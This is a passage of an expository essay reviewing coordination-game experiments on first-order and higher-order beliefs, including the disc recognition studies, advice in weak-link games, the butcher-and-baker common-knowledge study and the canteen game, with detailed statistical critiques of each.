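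Blume and Gneezy suggest that some of these choosers were gambling on the $10. They also consider a player who suspects that there is a way to guarantee a match but hasn't found it. She gives up the $6 in the hope of working it out, and picks black if she can't. Such suspicions usually make little difference in a game played once, but here they could lead a non-recogniser to send what looks like a recogniser's signal.

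The 12 choosers who gave up the $6 and chose the distinct sector when their partners did not know could not signal anything by doing so. They may have been gamblers too, or the curse of knowledge may have led them to assume that their partners would see the sector. Only 22.5 per cent of the uninformed partners chose it, so choosing it was worth $2.25 on average, less than the $6 they had given up. Some of the uninformed partners played each other instead of a chooser, but given the actual pairings, black would still have been the better choice for them overall, with a 0.34 probability of winning against 0.28.

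Giving up the money was not quite worthwhile, even with informed partners. Since 58 per cent of them chose the distinct sector, a chooser who did the same could expect $5.84, slightly less than the sure $6. The choosers who kept the money were therefore not too pessimistic, even in the session where signalling seemed to work. The signal was still useful to the partners, although some choosers picked black. Against the choosers who decided to play, the distinct sector won with probability 0.59 and black with probability 0.18.

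### Which doubt does playing alone remove?

Playing alone removes every doubt about a partner at once, so players with different doubts can make the same choices. A recogniser who thinks her partner has missed the distinct sector will pick black when she plays with him and the distinct sector when she plays alone. She will make the same two choices if she is sure he has seen it but thinks he takes her for a non-recogniser, or if she has no doubts about recognition at any level but expects him to pick black anyway.

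The Technion results are therefore evidence that beliefs about partners matter, but we cannot tell from them at which order of belief the doubts begin. The signalling sessions come closer to showing this, because a chooser who hopes to influence her partner has to consider what he will believe about her. But she may only expect him to look harder at the disc. Külpmann and Khantadze later added a prediction task to the game to help separate doubts about what a partner has seen from doubts about what he believes.

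## The experiment that separates first-order from higher-order doubt

Külpmann and Khantadze recruited 130 people at the University of Warwick and gave each of them three tasks on the easier disc, in random order and without feedback. In the task played alone, a participant chose a sector twice and earned £5 if she chose the same one both times. In the task played with a partner, each of the two chose a sector, and both earned £5 if they chose the same one. In the prediction task, a participant picked one sector and earned £2.50 each time another participant, playing alone, chose it.

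A player's beliefs about a partner don't affect his choices when he plays alone, so a recogniser predicting those choices only has to judge *r*, the probability that he has noticed the distinct sector. If he has noticed it, he will choose it both times, so predicting it earns her 5*r* pounds on average. If he has missed it, he should pick black both times and will hit the black sector she predicted half the time, so predicting black earns her 2.5(1 − *r*) pounds on average. These earnings are equal at *r* = 1/3, so a recogniser who predicts black thinks that at least two thirds of players have missed the sector. Külpmann and Khantadze write "more than 1/3" at one point, but their threshold implies two thirds.

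With a partner, she should choose the distinct sector only if *r* × *a* is at least 1/3, where *a* is again the probability that he will choose it if he has noticed it. If she predicts black and then picks black with a partner, her low *r* is enough to explain both choices, and Külpmann and Khantadze count this as a first-order failure. If she predicts the distinct sector but picks black with a partner, *r* seems high enough, so *a* must be too low, and they count this as a higher-order failure.

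The opposite combination, predicting black and then choosing the distinct sector with a partner, is inconsistent with their model because *r* × *a* can't be larger than *r*. They use it to check how often people give combinations that no belief would justify.

### What the recognisers chose

Of the 130 players, 75 chose the distinct sector both times when playing alone, which makes them recognisers. Another 44 chose black both times, and 11 did neither. The data table in the working paper gives these choices for the 75 recognisers.

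| Prediction | With a partner | Recognisers | How Külpmann and Khantadze classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sector | Distinct sector | 57 | Successful coordination |
| Black | Black | 7 | First-order failure |
| Distinct sector | Black | 7 | Higher-order failure |
| Black | Distinct sector | 2 | Unexplained |
| Another white sector | Distinct sector | 1 | Noise |
| Another white sector | Another white sector | 1 | Noise |

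The paper gives two success rates for recognisers. The 57 who chose the distinct sector in every task make up 76 per cent. Three others chose it with a partner after predicting something else, and including them raises the figure to 60, or 80 per cent. The text mistakenly gives 80 per cent as the share who chose it throughout. The abstract also describes the 76 per cent as a share of "the subjects" and says that 9 per cent of "the players" showed each kind of failure, but these are shares of recognisers. Of all 130 players, 44 per cent chose the distinct sector throughout and about 5 per cent showed each kind of failure.

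The recognisers who picked black were too pessimistic. When playing with a partner, 69 of all players chose the distinct sector and 55 chose black, so the distinct sector had a 53 per cent chance of matching a random partner and a black sector had a 21 per cent chance. Among recognisers, *a* was 0.8, well above the value of about 0.575 that a recogniser needed if she knew that 58 per cent of players were recognisers.

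First-order beliefs are clearly associated with choices. Seven of the nine recognisers who predicted black also picked it with a partner, compared with seven of the 64 who predicted the distinct sector. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. It is harder to say why the seven who predicted the distinct sector switched to black.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

Külpmann and Khantadze test both kinds of failure against the hypothesis that people choose sectors at random. Two choices alone, one prediction and one choice with a partner give 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. Only two of these count as a higher-order failure, one for each black sector the player can pick. Among 130 players, random choice would produce fewer than one such player on average, so finding seven gives a *p*-value below 0.00001.

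This is a weak test, and its tiny *p*-value is almost no evidence about people's beliefs, because it comes mostly from the choices they made alone. A random chooser would pick the distinct sector twice in those choices only one time in 25, and 75 people did so. If these 75 recognisers had chosen at random in the other two tasks, about six (8 per cent) would have shown the higher-order pattern and about 12 (16 per cent) the first-order pattern. Seven people showed each pattern. The recognisers obviously didn't choose at random, though, since 57 of them stuck to the distinct sector.

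A better comparison is with people who switched in the direction the model can't explain. Of the 64 recognisers who predicted the distinct sector, seven (11 per cent) switched to black with a partner. Of the nine who predicted black, two (22 per cent) switched to the distinct sector. If everyone had the same 12 per cent chance of switching between the tasks, we would expect about eight switches in the first direction and one in the second. The data fit this well without higher-order doubts. Külpmann and Khantadze point out that the unexplained pattern is rarer than either kind of failure. But if both kinds of switch were equally likely, a split of seven to two or wider in this direction would occur 9 per cent of the time.

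Picking a sector by mistake is a less plausible explanation. Külpmann and Khantadze admit that they both repeatedly picked the wrong white sector while testing the experiment. But if the seven had picked a wrong sector by mistake, about half of them should have picked one of the other white ones. All seven picked black, which would happen by accident about once in 128 times. They probably meant to pick black, though they may have been undecided between two options that seemed about equally good.

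The experimenters defend their result by arguing that their data contain little noise. They gave longer instructions than Blume and Gneezy, along with a quiz, and anyone who made a mistake got a hint and repeated that part. When playing alone, only 8 per cent of players chose neither the distinct sector twice nor black twice, against about 25 per cent in the earlier experiment. Across all three tasks, however, 26 of the 130 players (20 per cent) fit none of the expected patterns, which were the two kinds of failure, consistent choice of the distinct sector and consistent choice of black. Seven players is a small group by comparison. Even if all seven had higher-order doubts, the sample is small enough that the true share of recognisers with such doubts could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent.

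### Finding the sector halfway through

A player may also change her choice because she has only just noticed the distinct sector. Suppose she misses it while playing with a partner, picks black, and then notices it before the other two tasks. She will predict it and choose it when playing alone, so her choices will look like a higher-order failure even though she had no doubts about anyone. The next table shows the pattern expected from a player who picks black until she notices the distinct sector and picks that sector from then on.

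| When she finds the sector | Alone | Prediction | With a partner | Players with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After playing with a partner, before the other tasks | Distinct | Distinct | Black | 7 |
| After predicting, before the other tasks | Distinct | Black | Distinct | 2 |
| After playing alone, before the other tasks | Black | Distinct | Distinct | 2 |
| Just before playing alone, as her last task | Distinct | Black | Black | 7 |
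| Just before predicting, as her last task | Black | Distinct | Black | 5 |
| Just before playing with a partner, as her last task | Black | Black | Distinct | 0 |

Late discovery could therefore account for people in both groups of failures, and for the two recognisers whose choices the model can't explain. Külpmann and Khantadze reply that they explained all three tasks before anyone made a choice, so most insights probably came during the instructions and the quiz, whereas Blume and Gneezy handed out the instructions for their second task only after people had finished the first. Randomising the task order also prevents any one sequence from dominating the results, but it spreads late discoveries across the six patterns without removing them.

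Seven people showed strong signs of noticing the distinct sector partway through the experiment, after the instructions and quiz. They chose black twice when playing alone, which no recogniser has a reason to do, but predicted that someone else would choose the distinct sector. They are among 11 players classed as non-recognisers who made this prediction. Some of the 11 may have picked a white sector at random, but luck is a poor explanation for the seven, because random picks would land on the other white sectors twice as often as on the distinct one, and only two of the people who chose black twice alone predicted one of those other sectors.

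But late discovery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Playing with a partner was the last task for 43 people, and none of them deviated from the pattern in the table's final row. People may search harder when playing alone than when playing with a partner, or those who found the sector late may still have doubted that a partner had found it.

The effects of task order also suggest late discovery, and more strongly than the paper indicates. Külpmann and Khantadze report that people chose the distinct sector with a partner more often when this was their second task than when it was their first (*p* = 0.0277), but they dismiss the difference as a statistical accident. Their table of order effects omits six of the 130 choices made with a partner. The numbers who started with each of the other tasks imply that 53 people did the partner task first, but the table includes only 47. All 69 people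 who chose the distinct sector are already in the table, so the missing six apparently chose something else. With those six included, 22 of the 53 people who did the partner task first chose the distinct sector (42 per cent), compared with 47 of the 77 who did another task first (61 per cent). The one-tailed *p*-value for this comparison is about 0.02.

If the first group had matched the second, about ten more people would have chosen the distinct sector with a partner. That is enough to account for all seven apparent higher-order failures, but the other tasks may have made people trust their partners more instead of helping them find the sector. The data table doesn't list each player's task order. If most of the seven had started with a partner, late discovery of the sector would be the likelier explanation, but if most had already played alone, it would be ruled out for them.

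### First-order doubts that the prediction misses

Even a careful recogniser who noticed the distinct sector at the start could produce the higher-order pattern because of what she thinks others have noticed, without any doubt about what her partner believes. Her prediction is about someone playing alone, who may look harder for a sector that he can identify. She may think that 60 per cent of people notice the distinct sector when playing alone but only 30 per cent notice it when playing with a partner. She should then predict that the lone player will pick the distinct sector, but pick black herself when she plays with a partner.

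The Warwick procedure should have narrowed this gap. Everyone had heard about all three tasks beforehand, and in three of the six possible orders a partner had already played alone. A recogniser who took this into account would expect similar levels of recognition in the two tasks. We don't know whether players did take it into account, because nobody asked them.

The prediction also shows only whether *r* is above or below 1/3. Suppose a player puts *r* at 0.35 and thinks that nine recognisers in ten will choose the distinct sector. She predicts the distinct sector, but with a partner *q* is 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, so she picks black. Under the rule she counts as a higher-order failure, although she thinks most people have missed the sector and has almost no doubts about those who have seen it. A second player, who puts *r* at 0.9, would pick black only if she thought that fewer than about 37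 per cent of recognisers would choose the distinct sector. The two players have very different beliefs, but Külpmann and Khantadze put them in the same group.

A low *a* needn't come from doubts about recognition either. A player may expect other recognisers to pick black because it seems more popular or because she thinks they are careless. The higher-order group therefore includes anyone whose low expectations the prediction task can't explain, even people who have never wondered what a partner thinks of them.

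### How the payments affect the inference

The prediction task and the choice with a partner both pay up to £5. With a partner, a player wins either £5 or nothing, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice. In the prediction task she can also earn £2.50, so her attitude to risk can matter. If the other player has missed the distinct sector and picks black twice, a black prediction has a 1/4 chance of earning £5, a 1/2 chance of earning £2.50 and a 1/4 chance of earning nothing.

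This makes black attractive to cautious players. In the extreme case, a player who only wants to avoid earning nothing compares *r* with 3(1 − *r*)/4, so she predicts the distinct sector only if *r* is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Külpmann and Khantadze put the upper limit at 1/2, which is also too high. A cautious recogniser who puts *r* at 0.4 could therefore predict black and still choose the distinct sector with a partner, the pattern that was supposed to make no sense.

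A player who enjoys gambling causes the opposite problem. If she cares only about winning the full £5, she compares *r* with (1 − *r*)/4 and predicts the distinct sector whenever *r* is at least 1/5. With *r* at 0.25, she predicts it but picks black with a partner, so her first-order doubt would be mistaken for a higher-order one. But at that *r*, the distinct sector is the better prediction only for someone who likes risk so much that £2.50 is worth no more than a sixth as much to her as £5. Enjoyment of gambling therefore probably explains few of the seven, if any.

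Players could also spread their risk across tasks. They did all three tasks in each of two periods, and the experimenters drew one period and paid for everything in it. A player who has no idea how observant others are might predict the distinct sector and pick black with a partner, so that she has a chance of earning something either way. But she could reduce her risk further by doing the reverse, because a black prediction gives her two chances of a hit. Only two recognisers did that, so hedging isn't a convincing explanation for the other seven.

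The printed instructions also contain a mistake. They state the rule for playing with a partner correctly, but then give an example in which the players choose different sectors and "both of you earn £5 each". The quiz may have cleared this up, and the mistake may exist only in the printed appendix. If players saw it, it could have given them less reason to think hard about the one task on which the two groups of recognisers differ.

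### What a sharper test would need

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The entry *Philipp Külpmann* in the economics database IDEAS lists the study as a working paper with no journal version, and CitEc's *Philipp Külpmann*, a citation profile updated in 2026, records no citations of it. These databases miss many works, so an unpublished replication could exist. Külpmann's doctoral thesis, *Essays on teamwork* (2016), also has a chapter on higher-order beliefs and coordination failure. The German Research Foundation, which helped fund the research, dates the working paper's last revision to November 2018 in *Experimentelle Untersuchungen zur Rolle von Higher-Order Beliefs über die kognitiven Fähigkeiten Anderer*.

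The simplest improvement would be to ask players what a partner will choose when the two play together. If the seven recognisers expected black, beliefs would explain their choice, and if they expected the distinct sector, they probably made a mistake. Asking for a probability would also distinguish a recogniser who thinks that 35 per cent of people have noticed the sector from one who thinks that 90 per cent have. The experimenters could repeat the tasks to measure how often people change their answers for no reason. They could also pay for one randomly chosen task to remove the incentive to hedge.

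None of this would show why a recogniser expects black from a partner who has noticed the distinct sector. The experiment would also have to ask her to predict his beliefs. Külpmann and Khantadze considered adding a task in which players predict another player's prediction, but decided it would demand more attention and effort than most people would give. The task would also need care, because a non-recogniser predicts black whatever he thinks of others. If a recogniser expects her partner to predict black, she may think that he has noticed the sector but doubts that she will choose it, or that he has missed it himself.

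An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking her to predict the prediction of someone who made the same choices as she did when playing alone. If she recognised the distinct sector, she would know that this person had seen it too, but the question wouldn't point it out to a player who had missed it. If she then expected him to predict black, and picked black herself when paired with him, she would have a doubt about his beliefs that her first-order beliefs couldn't explain. The question should come after her other choices because it might create that doubt.

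Telling a recogniser that her partner is unusually clever may change how she reasons about the game as well as her estimate of what he has noticed. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) studies games played once without communication or focal points, and its model predicts that in some of them people are more likely to coordinate if they think they differ in cognitive ability. To isolate a higher-order doubt, an experimenter would therefore have to keep the recogniser's information about what her partner has noticed the same and change only what she learns about his information about her.

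## Experiments that vary who knows that others know

Experimenters can isolate higher-order doubts about facts more easily than doubts about insights. For example, they can tell a player a price, tell her that her partner has heard it too, and then vary whether her partner knows that she has heard it. They can't do this as cleanly with an insight such as noticing the disc's distinct sector, because telling a player that her partner has spotted something special would prompt her to look for it.

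The experiments in this section therefore use facts or advice, which limits what we can learn from them about recognition. Every player knows all the available actions, so there are no non-recognisers. In many of the experiments, the experimenter also describes the gap in the partner's knowledge, whereas a recogniser looking at the disc would have to think of it herself. We can learn how people respond to a higher-order doubt, but not how often they would think of one themselves.

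### Advice to choose the highest number

The advice experiments use the weak-link game, also called the minimum-effort game. In the version used in *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012), two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each player earns 6 plus the lower number, minus the difference between their own number and the lower one. If both choose 7, they earn 13 each. If one chooses 7 and the other chooses 1, the player who chose 7 earns 1 and the other earns 7.

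If she raises her number by one, she gains 1 if his number is at least as high as her new one, and loses 1 otherwise. She should therefore choose 7 if he is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. In a larger group, the lowest number anyone picks determines what everyone earns, so she must think it at least 50 per cent likely that all the others will choose 7. In a group of nine, if the others choose independently, she must be about 92 per cent sure that each of them will choose 7.

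In 2009, Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher published an experiment in which large groups played a game of this kind and left advice for the people who replaced them. The newcomers received the advice in one of three ways: privately, as a text they knew everyone else had too, or as a shared text that the experimenter also read aloud. According to Devetag and colleagues, groups reached the best equilibrium only when the experimenter read the advice aloud, and they ended up at the worst one when everyone had the text but it was not read aloud.

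Chaudhuri and colleagues called the second arrangement "almost common knowledge". But if everyone knows that everyone has the same text, the only remaining doubt is whether the others have read it and taken it in, which is much like doubting that they have recognised the best action. Suppose each of the others is 90 per cent likely to have read the advice, and that everyone who reads it follows it. That is ample with one partner, but the chance that all of eight partners have read it is only 43 per cent, so a mild first-order doubt is enough to stop the group from coordinating. The advice itself may also have done harm, since many players told their successors to play safe.

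Devetag and colleagues tested advice in a two-player game with 90 students in Rome. The students played 13 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. From the fourth round onwards, some received advice to choose 7, with the explanation that both players would earn the maximum if both did so. Before the fourth round, everyone also forecast the average number all participants would choose.

| Advice | Players | Both chose 7, rounds 4–13 | Average forecast |
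|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13.8% | 4.6 |
| On each player's own screen | 30 | 27.3% | 5.5 |
| Also sent to the partner, who confirmed receiving it | 26 | 52% | 6.2 |
| Read aloud | 18 | 28.8% | 5.9 |

Students who saw the advice only on their own screens did almost as well as those who heard it read aloud. They weren't told what anyone else had seen, but they expected others to choose higher numbers than students without advice expected. The researchers infer that these students assumed everyone had received the same advice. Players may therefore make assumptions about what others know that the experimenter doesn't control.

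The best results came when players sent each other the advice, which gave them second-level mutual knowledge of it. But each player had clicked a button to send the message "We suggest you to pick number 7" to a partner, who may have taken it as a promise. The researchers therefore ran three more sessions (18 students according to the paper, though the session sizes add up to 26) with new wording that made it clear the suggestion came only from the experimenter. Players had the same level of knowledge as before, but they no longer chose 7 significantly more often than those who saw the advice only on their own screens (*p* = 0.9) or heard it read aloud (*p* = 0.77). Most of the earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from the apparent promise.

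One result hints that second-level knowledge still helped. Pairs in which both players chose 7 were more common in the reworded sessions than when the advice appeared only on players' own screens (*p* = 0.02). However, the paper's *p*-values for joint choices seem to count every pair twice, once for each player. Counting each pair once would raise this *p*-value to about 0.1, which would still not account for the same people playing ten rounds.

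### A price from a messenger or a loudspeaker

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) gave people a story about a butcher and a baker. Each can earn a sure amount by working alone, the baker making dinner rolls and the butcher making chicken wings. They can also make hot dogs together, which pays more only when the price of hot dogs is high. In one version, each earns 1 alone and 1.1 if both make hot dogs at the high price. Someone who tries to make hot dogs without the other earns nothing. A baker who knows the price is high should therefore try only if the butcher is at least 91 per cent likely to join her.

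Krafft and colleagues describe the four conditions, in all of which the baker knows that the price is high:

- A messenger tells her that he has not seen the butcher today.
- The messenger tells her that the butcher knows the price but doesn't know that she does.
- The messenger tells her that he will give the butcher the price and let him know that she has it too, but the butcher won't know that she knows this.
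- A loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

In the second condition, the baker has no first-order doubt, because she knows that the butcher has heard the price. Her doubt is about whether he thinks she knows it. If he thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that she does, he should make chicken wings, so she should make dinner rolls. The third condition moves the doubt up one level, but she should still make dinner rolls.

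People tried to make hot dogs most often after the loudspeaker announcement and seldom when the messenger hadn't seen the butcher. The second and third conditions produced similar results, between these two. Comparing the second condition with the loudspeaker comes closest to isolating a higher-order doubt. The baker knows in both cases that the butcher has heard the price, but she is less willing to rely on him when he doesn't know that she has heard it too.

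Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that lets them coordinate. But a loudspeaker differs from a messenger in more than the levels of knowledge it creates. In the later paper *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (2026), De Freitas, Huang and Pinker accept that such results don't prove that people reason about each other's beliefs. A public event might prompt people to coordinate directly, much as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm without thinking about other corals.

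To test whether people infer beliefs about beliefs from public events, De Freitas and colleagues showed 57 people animations of two security guards in a library where someone spills coffee. In the public version, the guards see the spill and see each other watching it, while in the private version each sees the spill but not the other guard. The researchers then asked whether a guard had reason to believe a sentence with 18 layers of "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes", which nobody could follow in full. After the public version, 89.5 per cent agreed, compared with 17.5 per cent after the private version.

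People therefore connect public events with deep mutual knowledge, though they sometimes infer it where it doesn't exist. While designing the study, two of the researchers similarly assumed that one of their stories justified two levels of belief, until the third noticed that it didn't. But the study measured what people think characters in a story believe, and participants didn't have to risk anything on a partner.

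### Which strategy fits the hot-dog data?

Krafft and colleagues compared four strategies with the choices people made in the hot-dog experiment. Two of the strategies use common *p*-belief, which requires a probability of at least *p* at every level of belief. For each condition, the researchers worked out the highest *p* at which the baker could think that the high price was common *p*-belief.

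- **Rational *p*-belief:** She tries to make hot dogs only if this *p* is above the 91 per cent she needs.
- **Matched *p*-belief:** She tries with a probability equal to *p*, so at 50 per cent she tries half the time. People match probabilities in this way in many other kinds of decision.
- **Iterated maximisation:** She reasons through a fixed number of steps and makes the choice with the higher expected payoff.
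- **Iterated matching:** She also reasons through a fixed number of steps, but tries with a probability equal to the confidence she reaches.

To calculate the beliefs, the researchers assumed a 25 per cent chance that the price is high before anyone hears it. They also assumed that when the messenger might have told the other player something, a player thinks it 50 per cent likely that he did. Their formulas give the following chances that the baker will try, using the numbers of reasoning steps that fitted best, which were one for iterated maximisation and three for iterated matching.

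| What the baker knows | Rational *p*-belief | Matched *p*-belief | Iterated maximisation | Iterated matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The messenger hasn't seen the butcher | 0% | 25% | 0% | 2% |
| The butcher knows the price | 0% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| He also knows that she knows it | 0% | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| The loudspeaker announced it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matched *p*-belief fitted the data best, followed by iterated matching. The predictions of the two payoff-maximising strategies are too extreme. In iterated matching, a doubt has less weight the further up the chain it is, so the strategy predicts more attempts in the third condition than in the second. With common *p*-belief, the weakest belief has the same weight at any level, so attempts should be equally common in both conditions, as they were in the experiment.

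This is a reason to take common *p*-belief seriously as a description of how people think, but the evidence comes from only four conditions. The researchers call their results suggestive and had no separate data on which to test the model. They also made two choices partly to improve the fit: they set the initial chance of a high price at 25 per cent instead of 50, and took the messenger's remark in the first condition to mean that he wouldn't visit the butcher, rather than that he might or might not. The model's success in the first condition depends on both choices, because changing either raises the matched *p*-belief prediction from 25 to 50 per cent, the same as for the next two conditions.

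Matched *p*-belief is also a poor way to make money. A baker who thinks the butcher is 50 per cent likely to join her expects 0.55 from trying to make hot dogs, while making dinner rolls pays a sure 1. Krafft and colleagues focus on one set of payoffs because changing the payoffs made no difference to people's choices in the original experiment. The change should have made some difference if people were comparing their confidence with a switching threshold.

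### Meeting for coffee before nine

Bolander and colleagues built many levels of knowledge into a single game. Two co-workers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Ending up in different places is much worse than both going to the office.

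Suppose she arrives at 8:40. He arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50, so she knows that they both have time for coffee. But if he arrives at 8:50, he thinks she may be arriving at 9:00 and have to go to the office, so he may go there himself. Her only doubt is whether he knows that she has time.

If she arrives at 8:30 instead, she knows that he knows they both have time. But he may have arrived at 8:40, in which case he thinks she may have arrived at 8:50 and be unsure about him. Each ten minutes earlier moves the doubt up one level without removing it. If someone who arrives before 9:00 goes to the canteen, a partner who arrives ten minutes later must also go for them to meet, and so must someone who arrives ten minutes after that, until this requires someone to go who arrived too late to be allowed. The two are certain to meet only if both always go to the office.

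Few people followed this plan. About half of those who arrived at 8:50 chose the canteen, and so did about 90 per cent of those who arrived at 8:40, most of whom were confident that their partner would do the same. Yet when one player arrived at 8:40 and the other at 8:50, they went to different places almost half the time.

Their confidence cost them money in the main experiment, where each of 680 online participants started with $10 and lost some of it in every round. The loss depended on where the two players went and how certain the participant had said she was that they would make the same choice. The table shows three of the five levels of certainty.

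| Stated certainty | Both in the canteen | Both in their offices | In different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | $0.69 | $1.39 | $1.39 |
| Slightly certain | $0.47 | $0.94 | $1.96 |
| Very certain | $0.01 | $0.02 | $9.21 |

A player who arrives at 8:40 and goes to the canteen has about a one in four chance of missing her partner, because he is equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50, and half of those who arrive at 8:50 go to the office. She loses $2.31 on average if she says she is very certain, and $0.84 if she says she is only slightly certain. Going to the office would cost her at least $1.39, because he is probably in the canteen. She is right to go to the canteen, but the second-order doubt should make her much less confident that he will be there.

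Bolander and colleagues suggest that the office is the better choice at 8:50 because the penalty for a mismatch is high. But a player who goes to the office also pays that penalty if her partner is in the canteen. If everyone who arrives earlier goes to the canteen, someone arriving at 8:50 should go too and say that she is very uncertain. Going to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00 is therefore also an equilibrium, provided players state their certainty sensibly. This costs each player about $0.41 a round on average, compared with $0.02 if both always go to the office and say they are very certain. So even players who recognise the doubt and respond to it correctly may be unable to reach the better plan on their own.

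The online participants did far worse than they would have in either equilibrium, losing an average of $1.59 a round. Someone who always said she was very uncertain could never have lost more than $1.39 in a round, so overconfidence must explain part of the loss. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Participants didn't learn the safe plan from experience. After a mismatch, they chose the canteen slightly less often, but later mismatches occurred at earlier arrival times.

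The researchers also asked participants to imagine agreeing beforehand on a time when it would be safe to go to the canteen. Fewer than 4 per cent gave the correct answer, that there is no such time, and about three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00, though some may have been using "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. Choosing the canteen at 8:40 was reasonable given what others did, so it is weaker evidence that people overlooked the doubt than their answers about a safe time and the high certainty they stated.

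### Why the results differ

In all three experiments with pairs, some information about the situation or the partner made people more willing to take the risk. They chose 7 more often after seeing the advice, made hot dogs more often when they knew that the butcher had heard the price, and went to the canteen more often at 8:40 than at 8:50. Further levels of private knowledge made little difference. A public announcement clearly helped in the hot-dog experiment and in Chaudhuri and colleagues' large groups, but in the Rome experiment it worked no better than showing the advice on each player's own screen.

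Payoffs might explain part of this, since making hot dogs requires 91 per cent confidence in the partner and choosing 7 requires only 50 per cent. But changing the payoffs had no effect within the hot-dog experiment, and people in the canteen game took the risk despite severe penalties. An experiment by Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2010), which Devetag and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence that money matters. Groups of five played a weak-link game with new members each round. Advice didn't lead them to the best equilibrium, whether they read it privately or heard it read aloud, but a larger bonus that was announced publicly did. Groups that kept the same members generally succeeded without any help.

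Group size is a good explanation for the failures in large groups, because small doubts about each member add up to a large doubt about the whole group. But it cannot explain why a public announcement helped in the hot-dog experiment and not in Rome, because people in both dealt with one partner at a time.

A more likely explanation is what the experimenters told players about their partners' knowledge. In the hot-dog experiment, the messenger told the baker exactly what the butcher didn't know. In Rome, players with advice on their own screens heard nothing about their partners' screens and seem to have assumed that those showed the same advice, so reading it aloud could add little. The canteen game falls in between. Players had all the information they needed to find the doubt, but they had to work it out for themselves, and most didn't get far.

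In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave players random signals unrelated to their payoffs. Public signals helped players coordinate. Private signals, which were not common knowledge, could also guide players' choices if different players' signals were similar enough, even when following them was not an equilibrium.

A recogniser looking at the disc is in much the same position as a player in the Rome experiment with advice on her own screen. She has seen which action is best, and nobody has told her that her partner doesn't know she has seen it. The hot-dog experiment suggests that she might avoid the distinct sector if she were told this, but the Rome and canteen experiments suggest that she is unlikely to think of this doubt on her own.

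## Experiments that measure or reveal beliefs about beliefs

The hot-dog and canteen experiments controlled what players knew about each other's knowledge. Other researchers have studied what players expect of each other by asking them, telling them what a partner expects, or designing games in which their choices reveal it. Many of these experiments use the *stag hunt*, in which each of two players chooses between a risky action, which pays best but only if both take it, and a safer one. Both players can see the actions and all the payoffs, so they have little reason to doubt that their partner has seen the better outcome, but they can still doubt that their partner will aim for it.

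Economists usually call a player's belief about her partner's action a first-order belief, and her belief about what he expects her to do a second-order belief. Both are about how people play, not whether they recognise the best action. Calling the first her *forecast* and the second her *guess about his forecast* helps to distinguish them from beliefs about recognition.

### Asking players what they expect

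In *Which Expectations to Follow*, Neumann, Bengart and Vogt (2023) had 151 people in Magdeburg, mostly students, play a stag hunt once, and analysed the answers of 142. Payoffs were in points, with 100 points worth €6.

| | He plays A | He plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays A** | 200, 200 | 0, 120 |
| **She plays B** | 120, 0 | 150, 150 |

If he plays A with probability *q*, A earns her 200*q* on average and B earns her 150 − 30*q*. Her switching threshold is therefore about 0.65, almost twice the threshold on the disc.

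Each player predicted her partner's choice and what he expected her to choose. She stated her confidence in each prediction and earned more for accurate answers. About 83 per cent of players chose A. Their median forecast gave the partner a 0.9 chance of choosing A, compared with 0.4 among the 24 players who chose B. The median guesses about the partner's own forecast were also 0.9 and 0.4. The players who chose B were too pessimistic. On average, A earned 166 points and B earned 125.

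Neumann and colleagues then fitted two statistical models of the players' choices, both of which included attitudes to risk. One used the forecasts and the other used the guesses about the partner's forecast. The model with the guesses fitted better, with a pseudo R-squared (a measure of fit) of 0.505 against 0.381. They suggest that a mask-wearing campaign might therefore do more by changing what people think others expect of them than by changing what they expect others to do.

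The data don't support that advice. Players' forecasts and their guesses about the other player's forecast had a correlation of 0.81, so the researchers never put them in the same model. We therefore can't tell what a player's guess about the other's forecast adds once her own forecast is known. The difference in fit is also uncertain. The researchers give a range of 0.279 to 0.483 for the weaker model and point out that the other model's 0.505 lies outside it, but 0.505 is an estimate too. A simpler measure shows little difference, with 109 players choosing the best reply to their own forecast and 114 choosing the action that fitted their guess about the other player's forecast.

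Even a much better fit would not show that beliefs about beliefs caused the choices. A player's best reply depends only on what she expects her partner to do, so his expectations matter to her only as a clue to his action, unless she also cares about disappointing him. She might, since he gets nothing if she plays B when he plays A. This motive, which economists call guilt aversion, would make her guess about his forecast affect her choice directly, but out of concern for him rather than doubt about coordination.

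Choices may also influence beliefs. A player asked what her partner expects her to do already knows what she has done or means to do, and may assume that he expects it. *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* reports a similar bias in a different game, where people's beliefs about how others would respond tended towards their own responses. This could make a player's guesses about her partner's forecast match her choices especially closely, because they are guesses about her own action.

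The questions also missed some important doubts, because players guessed which action their partner predicted but not how sure he was. A partner who thinks the player is 55 per cent likely to choose A and one who thinks she is 95 per cent likely to both predict A, but only the second should choose A himself. In addition, the lowest point on the confidence scale, 0, meant "absolutely uncertain", but the payment rule treated it as certainty that the prediction was wrong. Someone who predicted A but had no idea whether that was right should have answered 50, but may have answered 0.

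Results from other games are mixed. Neumann and colleagues cite an experiment by Charles Manski and Claudia Neri on hide-and-seek, a game of pure conflict. Players' choices fitted their forecasts of what the other player would do better than they fitted their guesses about the other player's forecast.

### Telling players what their partners expect

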